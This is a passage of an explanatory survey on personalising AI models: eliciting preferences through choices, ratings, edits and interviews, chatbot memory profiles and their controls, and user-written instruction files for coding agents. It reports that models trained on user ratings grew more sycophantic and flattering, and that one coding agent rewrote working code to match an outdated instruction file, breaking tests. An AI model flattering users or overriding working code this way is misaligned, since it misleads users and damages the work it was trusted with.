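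In practice the system has to infer the weights from the choices. If someone picks the curry, it can infer only that they probably give spice more weight than plants. That fits a person who loves spice, but also one who doesn't care about spice and wants meat. Offering the same lamb curry hot or mild would help tell them apart.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. Two choices can distinguish four positions on a scale and three can distinguish eight, so placing one preference on a seven-point scale takes at least three choices. Five such preferences have 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations, and 14 choices can distinguish only 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Setting all five therefore takes at least 15 choices, while someone who already knew what they wanted could set five sliders in five movements.

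Even the figure of 15 assumes perfect questions and perfectly consistent answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people both rate and rank the same four chatbot conversations. The ratings and the ranking agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

### Asking questions that are worth answering

A choice between two options gives a full bit of information only if the system rates them equally likely to be picked. If it already gives one option a 95% chance, the answer provides 0.29 bits on average. But an unpredictable answer isn't always useful, because someone who likes both options equally will pick at random. The best questions are those where the user has a clear preference that the system can't yet predict.

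Pădurean and colleagues' method, UserAlign, looks for such questions. It generates 20 answers to the user's request and represents each as a list of 64 numerical features. It then shows the user two answers. The first is the best according to its current estimate of the user's weights. The second is the one that could beat the first by the most under some set of weights that still fits the user's choices so far. After each choice, it discards every set of weights that contradicts that choice. It can stop when no other answer could beat the current best by more than a small margin.

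Finding one good answer among 20 takes fewer choices than measuring someone's taste in full. In principle, five perfect questions could be enough.

They tested UserAlign with 960 people, who chose between either meal suggestions or pictures of video game heroes. At the end, people compared the answer the method had selected with the model's ordinary answer. The table shows how often they preferred the selected one when choosing according to their own tastes:

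| How the system selected the answer | Meals, 5 choices | Meals, 10 choices | Pictures, 10 choices | Pictures, 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Choices between random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| At random, ignoring choices | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

Most of the benefit came from asking people to choose at all, even between random pairs. Each figure in the first two rows comes from only 120 sessions, so UserAlign's lead over random pairs could be due to chance, especially for pictures. Its lead was larger when people played a character described to them, such as 89.2% against 78.3% for meals after ten choices. UserAlign treats every choice as free of error, which probably suits someone acting out a written description better than someone deciding what they feel like eating.

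The method also starts again with each new request. Ten comparisons can show the user up to 20 meal suggestions, and there are only 20 in total, so the user could have read the list instead. Choices are more useful when the system can reuse them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a method that learns a set of basic scoring functions from many people's choices, so a new user's choices only have to determine how much each function counts. In the paper's study with volunteers, the algorithm chose 15 pairs for each person to compare, and those choices were meant to apply to later prompts too.

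### Building an image style from ratings

This kind of control suits image generators because people can compare two pictures at a glance, even if they can't put the difference into words. *Personalization*, an older help page for the image generator Midjourney, describes how users ranked pairs of pictures on its website and could then apply their taste to any prompt.

In *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, the pseudonymous writer gwern called Midjourney's personalisation feature inefficient, noisy and crude, though still worth using. After 5,445 ratings, gwern felt that those past about 400 had added very little. gwern blamed the choice of pairs, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model beside an abstract De Stijl painting. Someone who picks the painting may dislike swimsuits, photographs or Instagram, or may have noticed a flaw in the photo. gwern argued that the two pictures should be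 as alike as possible except in style, and guessed that 50 well-chosen comparisons could personalise the results better than 1,500 or more of the existing ones. This was one person's experience, and another user, who had ranked about 2,000 mostly bad images, replied that the result had somehow captured their taste.

Midjourney has since changed the process. In the release described in *Profiles and Moodboards*, users needed 40 ratings to start, and the company expected a profile to be fairly stable by 200 and to keep improving up to 2,000. As *Personalization and Web Updates* explains, Midjourney then replaced pairs with a scrolling list of images to click, partly because one-against-one comparisons made some people anxious. Clicking can also convey more information. Someone who selects the pictures they like from a set of eight gives a yes or no for each, which provides up to eight bits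 instead of the one bit from choosing between a pair.

A newer tool, Midjourney's *Style Creator*, works in a similar way. The user picks sample images, and the program infers a style from both the picked and the unpicked ones. It periodically redraws the user's own prompt in that style. Midjourney estimates that most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and barely change after 15. Each round produces a code that the user can add to any later prompt.

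The previews are useful because people can judge the inferred style by its results. They can also return to the code from an earlier round if a later one goes wrong. But the code is unreadable, so a user who notices that every picture has turned blue can't delete "blue" and can only keep picking pictures that aren't blue. Styles may also look different with another prompt, since a detailed prompt mixes its own style into the preview.

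### Training a chatbot on its user's ratings

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest test with chatbots. About two years after 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models in 2023, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back. Each talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was trained on everybody's ratings and learned a separate setting for each person from that person's ratings. The second was trained on everybody's ratings without the personal settings. The third had a description of the person in its prompt, and the fourth was the ordinary model.

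After one reply from each, people chose the individually trained version 31.8% of the time, the version trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the prompted version 17.7%. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the individual version 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it. The pooled version therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement without any individual training. Personal data added only a modest improvement, though the base model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the same ratings.

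Training on the ratings also taught the models behaviors that people may not have meant to ask for. Both trained versions wrote longer answers, flattered and agreed with people more, and acted more like a friend, all of which people rewarded. Each additional 100 characters in the first reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%, and more sycophantic answers got higher ratings even after adjusting for length. Someone who preferred an answer because it was specific, and didn't mind the flattery, would have given the same rating as someone who wanted flattery.

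The prompted version did badly largely because its replies were short, so it is hard to tell whether the descriptions were wrong about people or just made the model write less.

On average, people rated methods that rely on explicit judgements or stated preferences as more acceptable (74.2 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits (52.5).

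### Learning from corrections

An edit can give a system far more information than a choice, because it shows what the user would have preferred to read. Many people already edit drafts, so providing this information takes them no extra work.

Gao and colleagues set out the standard version of this in 2024 as PRELUDE, short for preference learning from users' direct edits. The system writes a summary or an email, and the user corrects it if necessary. A language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "short sentences, no jargon". For similar tasks, the system retrieves the preferences from the most relevant earlier cases and adds them to the prompt. The system is working well if the user has less to correct over time. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that this combines two problems,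 since the system must recognise the kind of task before it infers what the user wants for it.

Developers can also use edits to train a model to imitate the corrected text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need little editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares such methods theoretically.

Gao and colleagues used language models to simulate users. Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of the study with both human and simulated participants, in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles for a particular audience, such as children watching television. One version of the system put the last five edits in its prompt as examples, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the edits.

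With simulated users, both learning methods needed less correction than the third version after one edit, but then stopped improving. With real people, the version that used examples showed no significant improvement across ten summaries. The version with a list improved, but only eight people remained in that group, and all of them seemed to have only cut sentences, without rewriting any. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped.

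The study is weak evidence against learning from edits in general. It used an old model, left out the retrieval step, and kept only 30 of its 76 recruits after removing people who dropped out, rushed or left the first summary unchanged. But it explains why simulations can make these methods look better than they are. GPT-4o's simulated edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made the preference behind them easy to guess. When people edited the summaries for children, the results averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for the simulated users. People who are tired or in a hurry stop editing when the text is good enough, so they don't necessarily like the words they leave alone.

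The inferred preferences were often true but useless. In one case the system recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but didn't record the length before or after the edit, so later summaries stayed as long as before.

Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap for choices. They had GPT-4o play each of their participants and hold its own conversations with the four models. Overall, it ranked the models in the same order as people did, but it picked the individual's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

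### Edits that the system can't explain

Some edits contain facts that the model never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical visits in which clinicians corrected notes drafted by an AI product. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that had no basis in the information the model was given. For example, a clinician might add a test result that arrived after the visit, and a model trained to reproduce that edit learns to make up plausible test results.

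Real edits of this kind are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a public substitute from 5,821 hospital stays. Small models drafted a summary of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the draft to match what the clinician had written. Training on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but also increased the unsupported content. Jeong and colleagues then split each edit into its smallest meaningful changes, sorted these by type and undid the ones that had no basis in the records or reflected personal style. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and wrote summaries that the records mostly supported.

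They removed personal style, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs, because they wanted one model for all clinicians. A preference control needs to keep personal style and filter out the rest. *DoubleAgents* (2025), an assistant that plans and writes outreach emails, tells its model to ignore edits to content such as dates and to summarise only changes of format and style, along with the circumstances. One of its examples records that the user changed "Best regards" to "Thanks" when first writing to Jack about available dates. Recording the circumstances is sensible because the user may sign off that way with everyone, only with Jack, or only when asking for a favour.

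### Learning from the user's own writing

A person's old emails show many habits they have never put into words. The simplest way to use these emails is to paste a few into the prompt and ask the model to write in the same style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this on ordinary writers, including 150 authors of emails from the energy company Enron and 100 bloggers, and found that models struggled to imitate them. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that with examples alone, models default to formal phrases.

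In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues introduced DITTO, a training method that turns a handful of example texts into choices. The model attempts the same task as the user, and training teaches it to rank the user's text above its own attempt. Five texts and ten attempts at each would give 50 comparisons without asking the user any questions. The trial-error-explain method adapts this idea to work without training. The model writes a draft, compares it with the user's text, explains where the draft fell short, and adds both the draft and the explanation to its prompt.

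Examples have the same ambiguity as choices. If all five emails apologise for a late reply, the model may learn that the user likes to apologise. *Small Is Enough* (2026) deals with this by holding the content fixed. Three helper models each rewrite 40 of the user's paragraphs in typical AI prose, which gives 120 pairs, and a small add-on to another model learns to turn each rewrite back into the original. Both sides of a pair say roughly the same thing, so the add-on should mostly learn style. The user's documents can stay on their computer.

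Another approach is to show the model what the user doesn't sound like. One of the methods compared in *PersonalBench* (2026) gives the model texts by three other authors, labelled as styles to avoid, along with figures such as average sentence length for each author. This could help the model tell one blogger's habits from those of bloggers in general.

Users don't always want a good imitation of their own writing, though. Someone who writes long, tangled emails may be using an AI model to write clearer ones. A clearer email would fail authorship tests and judge-model evaluations that compare new text with the user's old texts.

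### Letting the model ask

A model can also interview the user. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who says they like reading about tennis. That person might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve, and the model could find out which by asking one question.

In one set of experiments, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for the person to judge. Other people wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases, and its score was the probability it had given to the person's answer. If it put the chance of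 "yes" at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

The 388 participants were spread over many combinations of task and method, with 20 to 30 people in each. Questioning often led to better predictions than the paragraphs did, and people found it took less effort. They also said it raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The study is a fairly direct test of faithfulness, because people judged the same cases as the model. But if preferences form during questioning, some of those considerations may have changed people's minds rather than revealed what they already thought.

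*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) suggests that asking the right questions is still the hard part. In its tests with simulated users who answered questions but volunteered nothing, models often failed to produce a summary that suited the user. When the model also showed a draft summary for the user to comment on, success rates rose, often to nearly 100%. The paper describes such engaged users as unrealistic. That may be too pessimistic, since reacting to a draft is much easier than describing a preference from scratch. However, real users may not have a complete list of preferences to consult, as the simulated users did.

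### Showing the user what the system inferred

A system can infer the wrong reason for a user's preference from any kind of input, and then apply it for months. More data doesn't necessarily help. If a user always picks answers that are both longer and more specific, the system can't tell which quality mattered. Varying one quality at a time, as with the hot and mild curries, would show which one did, but a system can do this only for qualities it has identified as possible reasons.

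The other remedy is to write the inferred preference as a sentence that the user can correct. For example, a user can easily change "You prefer short summaries" to "You prefer summaries under 90 words, but only for managers". Editable descriptions like this improved predictions in the experiments on moral dilemmas and films described earlier. A system can also turn a whole set of ratings into written principles. The user has to work with words again, but only to check and correct them.

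*Promptile* (2026) collects reusable preferences from a person's past prompts and suggests them as fragments for new ones, which the person can accept, reject, replace or revise. If someone keeps rewriting a fragment in the same way, Promptile saves the new wording and offers it first in similar situations. If they often reject a fragment, Promptile suggests it less in similar situations. A revision shows what was wrong with the fragment, but a rejection is ambiguous, since the person may disagree with the preference or may just not need it for that prompt.

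## Preference profiles and memory

Promptile asks before it uses a stored preference, while consumer chatbots mostly consult a preference profile in the background and apply whatever the system selects as relevant. This background use saves people from repeating themselves, but a mistake in the profile can affect many answers before anyone notices.

### From a remark to an answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about restaurants in March and mentions that they're vegetarian. In June they ask for a week of dinner ideas. Five things have to go right for the June answer to suit them.

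The system has to record the remark. In ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, the model did this during the conversation by sending a short note, such as "User is vegetarian", to a storage tool. The system then has to keep its notes usable as they pile up, often by summarising them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process that draws on many conversations and rewrites what ChatGPT has stored. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

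In June, the system has to select the note about being vegetarian as relevant to dinner. One common method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches stored text for passages related to the request. Claude uses it to search past chats. The program then adds the selected text to the model's input, alongside the request. The model can still ignore the note, just as it can ignore a typed instruction.

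If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, the preference would shape the answer about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A user who gets a recipe for chicken can't tell which step failed. The user should add the preference to the profile if the system never recorded it, but adding it again may not help if the model received the note and did not apply it.

A stored profile has a big advantage over the internal guesses that TalkTuner displays, because it is ordinary text that users can read and correct directly if the company shows it to them.

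### Written and inferred profiles

People can write a profile themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car", which users can add, edit and delete one at a time. ChatGPT users can similarly write standing instructions, called custom instructions.

The alternative is to let the system infer the profile from conversations. This takes no effort from users and can pick up habits they would never think to write down. But an inferred entry may describe something the user never said or wanted, while a written entry, even if vague or out of date, is at least in words the user chose. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all infer details from chats and also save things on request.

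### What ChatGPT remembered

The most detailed evidence on inferred profiles comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from the United States and Europe. The users had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to researchers. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories for 65 of them, about 32 each. All the memories predate OpenAI's 2026 redesign.

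ChatGPT saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". The terms they list are all English, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. It would also miss lasting instructions such as "From now on, use British spelling". Still, it would have to miss a great many requests to change the finding that ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked.

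GPT-4o labelled the contents of the memories and found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of them and psychological information, such as wishes, plans and emotions, in 52%. The 28% figure is less certain, because GPT-4o agreed with human labels 74% of the time on personal data, compared with 93% on psychological information.

Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. That is about 38% of all the memories, so most of the profile doesn't record preferences. The other memories may still affect answers, since a chatbot can use where someone lives to recommend nearby restaurants.

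Some of the stored information is also sensitive. OpenAI's policy stated that ChatGPT wouldn't store information about things like health unless the user asked, yet ChatGPT's memories contained health information for 35% of participants. Dash and colleagues suggest keeping such details out by rewording the request. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" could become "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The second version gets much the same advice without stating anything about the user.

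### Accurate memories that misstate a preference

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. They measured this by checking how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47%.

Matching words is a weak test of meaning, since "User likes coriander" shares most of its words with "My sister likes coriander, but I can't stand it." In a more informative second check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from what they said. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see.

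Even a well-supported memory can misstate a preference, because people ask for many things that they don't want every time. If someone asks for a shorter summary, a system can accurately record the request, but one request is little evidence that they prefer short summaries in general. In the study, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." That's a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else.

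Participants in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* found similar mistakes when they looked at inferences from their own chat histories. One complained that the system had treated a single request as a habit. Another had pasted in a job description, and the system mistook a detail of the job for a fact about the applicant.

Before building *Promptile*, its designers examined 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and interviewed them about what they would want to reuse. Some preferences made sense only in context. For example, "make this simple enough for a primary school student" is hard to understand without the answer the user was complaining about. The users thought a prompt should count as a preference only if it reliably gave good results. One said they would reword a prompt that performed badly, even if it expressed what they wanted. A system that saves requests without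 checking their results will therefore store failed attempts along with the wording people settled on.

### Details that models invent

Errors can also arise later, when a model uses the information it has about someone. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then asked the models to do six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment.

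Claude Opus 4.7 judged the 143,616 claims that the answers made about these people. It accepted a claim if it was stated in the three facts or followed from them by one step of common sense. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims went further, relying on a stereotype or having no basis at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates, at about 35%, and GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. A human checked 400 claims and agreed with Opus 4.7 95% of the time about whether a claim went too far.

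These rates are far higher than the 9% of ChatGPT's memories that had weak or no support. The main reason is probably that some of the tasks require making up details. For example, knowing only that someone is a software engineer who climbs rocks and owns a cat is not enough to describe their apartment. In the apartment task, 59% of claims were unsupported, compared with 27% in the task of choosing a gift. The gift task is closer to what people ask of a chatbot with memory, but 27% is still high.

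The judge also counted a guess as unsupported even if it happened to match the rest of the invented person's profile. This makes sense for a study of what models know about people, but a correct guess does no harm to someone who just wants a good gift, so the rates overstate how often the user would be worse off.

One possible safeguard is to have the model check its own claims before saving them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the outside judge flagged 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest of their own claims tended to make the most unsupported ones, although this pattern is uncertain with so few models. Self-checks were better at ranking a single model's claims from safest to most doubtful, and a chatbot could use that ranking to choose which inferences to show the user for confirmation.

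Invented details do more damage once they enter the profile, because the model may then treat them as evidence. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues had 12 models maintain profiles of two fictional users over eight rounds of conversation. Nine models added inferred details at a steady rate, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. But the prompt told the models to preserve existing details, so the result may reflect that instruction more than how any product behaves.

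Dash and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's earlier memories influence its later ones, because word overlap rose from 70% to 84% when they included memories from other conversations. This is weak evidence, since searching more text usually turns up more matching words.

### Whether models follow the profile

OpenAI says its 2026 redesign improved memory in three ways, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the scores from the company's internal tests:

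| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences in almost three in ten cases. If the test covers all five steps described above, ChatGPT could score 71.3% even if each step worked about 93% of the time.

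Some preferences in the test are instructions about the conversation, such as never mentioning a certain person again. Others are constraints, such as a vegetarian diet, or are only implied, such as wanting local suggestions when the user lives near San Francisco. The vegetarian example tests whether ChatGPT suggests suitable meals when the user asks for help with meal preparation.

That measures whether a preference has an effect where it should, but not whether it stays out of answers where it doesn't belong. A chatbot that made every menu vegetarian, including one for a barbecue the user was planning for clients, would get full marks. A better test would pair each request where the preference applies with a similar one where it doesn't. This chatbot would then score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

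An OpenAI demonstration shows how hard it can be to decide how much memory should shape an answer. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT recommends several hawker centres, the food courts that are among the city's best-known attractions. With memory, it puts restaurants that take reservations first because the user dislikes cramped solo seating, and it ranks hawker centres last. It also calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict".

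OpenAI presents the second answer as the better one, and its emphasis on wildlife and photography probably suits this user. But a person who avoids cramped seating at home might happily put up with it on a trip to Singapore. The answer at least gives its reason, so the user can object. If it had left out the hawker centres without comment, a first-time visitor might not have realised that anything was missing.

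Sun and colleagues cite research that looks more directly at misapplied memories. Some of it sorts these failures into irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition, and other studies found that a user's history distorted answers to factual questions. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from users. A doctoral student working on combustion said that old questions about the subject later turned up in unrelated course material. Another participant had to start again in a new environment because a model kept revising code to meet their first requirement.

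Preferences and facts can also go out of date. According to OpenAI's explanation of the redesign, which Thurrott quotes, the old list of saved memories could contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was true when ChatGPT saved it, but a marathon training plan would be bad advice for someone with a sprained ankle.

### What users can see and change

The three main chatbots now show users at least part of their profiles. The table draws on OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's help page on personalisation in Gemini. Details of Gemini's newest feature come from Keverenge (2026), *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*.

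| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A general summary, which may leave things out | A list of topics, each of which opens to show its text | A summary sorted into categories such as work and interests, with a history of changes |
| How to correct it | Type a correction, or highlight text and correct it | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude what to change | Edit or remove individual details |
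| How to do without it for one chat | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Turn memory off before the first message | Turn personalisation off at any point in the chat |

Google officially offers Gemini's summary only to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found that it worked in a browser with a free account in another country.

ChatGPT's profile is the hardest of the three to inspect. Since June 2026, OpenAI has been moving users from a list of separate memories to the broader profile that its background process maintains. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* warned that users can't see all of it, and OpenAI's help page confirms this. The summary users see may omit details that are less relevant, don't suit a summary or come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

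Summarising makes sense because few people would read a complete record of several years of conversations. But a summary is likely to show the main facts about someone's job and hobbies and leave out the system's small assumptions about their taste. Tom's Guide points out that users can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, while a wrong assumption by the system is much harder to see. Some users can still switch back to the old list, which is easier to check but more likely to be out of date.

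ChatGPT can also show sources below an answer, such as an old chat or a saved memory that contributed to it. This helps users see what the system selected for that request, though the list may also be incomplete.

Gemini lets users check the profile's effect more directly. A user who gets a personalised answer can select "Try without personalization", and Gemini writes the answer again. If the second version recommends better restaurants, the profile may be the problem. One comparison isn't conclusive, because the two answers would differ somewhat by chance anyway, but it's much quicker than reading the profile and guessing.

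Removing information from an assistant's memory can take several steps. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the original. With Claude, deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, such as their email, users have to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app.

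Anthropic keeps more out of the profile by default. Claude saves information about topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user turns that setting on, and it displays a notice each time it does. It never saves certain details, such as financial account numbers and immigration status, even on request. These limits protect people who don't check their settings, but someone whose diet depends on a medical condition will have to turn the setting on or keep explaining the condition.

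### What people want to control

The 18 ChatGPT users in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* were mostly curious about what a system could infer about them. They rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was about 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants picked about half of the inferences because they stood out, and the research tool selected the rest because they were the most sensitive, so an ordinary profile would probably contain a smaller share of uncomfortable ones.

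Participants thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't worth the system knowing. Twelve people objected to having different parts of their lives mixed together. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

People were also less comfortable with inferences that felt intrusive when they were surprising (an average comfort of 1.74) than when they were expected (3.17). Companies might therefore reduce discomfort by showing people their profiles before an unexpected detail appears in an answer about something else.

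People also wanted to correct wrong inferences, but some were content for the system to keep accurate ones that made them uncomfortable, as long as they could restrict their use. They were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using inferences to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58). Current chatbot settings are better suited to correcting and deleting information than to restricting its use. For example, a user can delete the fact that they have children, but can't easily let the chatbot use it for holiday plans and not for work emails.

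Interviews published by Zhang, Ma and colleagues in August 2025 suggest that many people don't understand chatbot memory well enough to manage it. The 18 participants were in China, mostly students in their twenties, and the questions were mainly about ChatGPT. Some participants thought a chatbot remembers things only within one conversation, and others thought it adds their chats to its training data. One participant had "just enabled the function, and never opened the management interface", so the controls there were of no use to them.

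Others wanted to approve new memories, set dates for deleting them, see what an update had replaced and know which memories an answer had used. Companies have since added some of these features, such as ChatGPT's sources and Gemini's history of changes. One participant wanted no memory at all, so that each task would be independent.

### Convenience and upkeep

Each of these controls also adds work for the user. Dash and colleagues counted 22,971 user messages and 2,050 memories in the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything. If it had asked for approval each time it saved a memory, people would have had to answer a question about once every eleven messages. Many would soon start approving everything without reading it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who recommend asking for approval, acknowledge that more control can tire people out.

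People who write their own profiles have to remember to update them when they move to another city, finish a project or start eating meat again. OpenAI's background process does this updating for them, but it also makes changes they may never see. The reviewer at Tom's Guide decided to leave the new memory on and read the summary every so often, which seems reasonable for most people.

Chatbots could also ask for confirmation more selectively. An inference that affects one answer about a holiday isn't worth confirming, but one that would shorten every future answer probably is. Contradictions are also worth asking about. If someone who asked for brief answers last month starts asking for more detail, the chatbot could ask whether the preference has changed or this topic is an exception.

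### Separate profiles for work and private life

Several of the people interviewed in China wanted to switch between identities or choose which memories applied to a task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues recommend separate workspaces, each with its own memory, and suggest that new chats could start with no memory until the user selects one. Separate workspaces would have helped the person who didn't want ChatGPT to remember family matters at work. They would also suit people who like formal answers in one setting and jokes in another, because a single profile can only record those preferences as a contradiction or a complicated rule.

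Chatbots already offer something close to this through projects, which are folders for related chats. ChatGPT has a project-only setting that blocks memory from passing between a project and other chats. Claude gives each project its own memory, but by default it also uses the user's general memory there, and it can use the project's memories in other chats. To separate the two completely, a user has to turn off "Use account memory" for that project.

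Sharing memory between products adds a further complication. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's chat memory to Cowork, a tool that carries out tasks for the user. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) pointed out that people had limited ways to keep the two separate. Anthropic now lets users turn memory off for an individual Cowork task, but they can't change this setting once the task starts.

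Complete separation also has drawbacks. A nut allergy matters at a client dinner as much as at home, so a person with two profiles has to record and update it in both. People also have to choose the right profile before they start, and someone planning a work trip with a free weekend at the end would need both. By default, Claude's projects add to a general memory, which works well for the allergy but lets family matters into work chats. A better default might be to share a short list of facts the user has marked as applying everywhere and keep everything else in the workspace where it came up.

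## Constitutions written or edited by users

A constitution is a list of principles for the model to follow, such as "Ask for my budget before you suggest a hotel" and "Say so when you're guessing." A preference profile, by contrast, mostly records facts about a person, and the model has to infer from them how to act.

Users write a constitution once and it applies to every later request, whereas they would have to retype the same sentences in a prompt for each new conversation. Because a constitution is a list, users can also read the principles one at a time, switch one off to see what changes, and reword one without touching the others.

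Developers write the best-known constitutions. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training a model on a list of the developer's principles. These principles affect everyone who uses the model, and users can't edit them. A user's constitution affects only that person's conversations, and a community's constitution affects a group, such as a software team. The simplest user constitution is a few lines in a chatbot's custom instructions.

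### Whether models follow standing instructions

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision. People give them instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agents read at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) explains that human contributors learn a project's norms when others review their work, but an agent often starts without that history, so people write the norms down for it.

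McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested one trivial rule. A configuration file told the agent Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60–68% of functions in the main tests, whereas the agent never added it without the rule.

The agent followed the rule about as often in a file of 500 lines as in one of 25. The rule's position in the file made no clear difference, and neither did a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to drop as the agent wrote more functions in a session, though McMillan noticed this only during the analysis, and the pattern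 varied between tasks.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow instructions from real projects. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction, then ran the programs on changes agents had made. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54% in every relevant set of changes and 37% in none.

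This split is partly due to thin evidence. The typical instruction had only three relevant sets of changes, and a quarter of instructions had just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But if agents followed every instruction 60% of the time at random, only 28% of the instructions with three sets would score 0% or 100%, so chance can't explain most of the split. Faulty checking programs might explain more of it. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the programs and found that only 71% tested what the instruction meant. Some looked for a file name that the instruction had given only as an example, and such a program would probably report failure every time.

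Many instructions can't be checked this way. If a file tells an agent to run a program that looks for style errors, the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. Chatbot users have a similar problem with an instruction like "consider the counterarguments first", because they see only the answer.

Models can also keep following a standing instruction after it is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code. For example, the file told agents to report progress with one command, while all the code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote working code to match the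 file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

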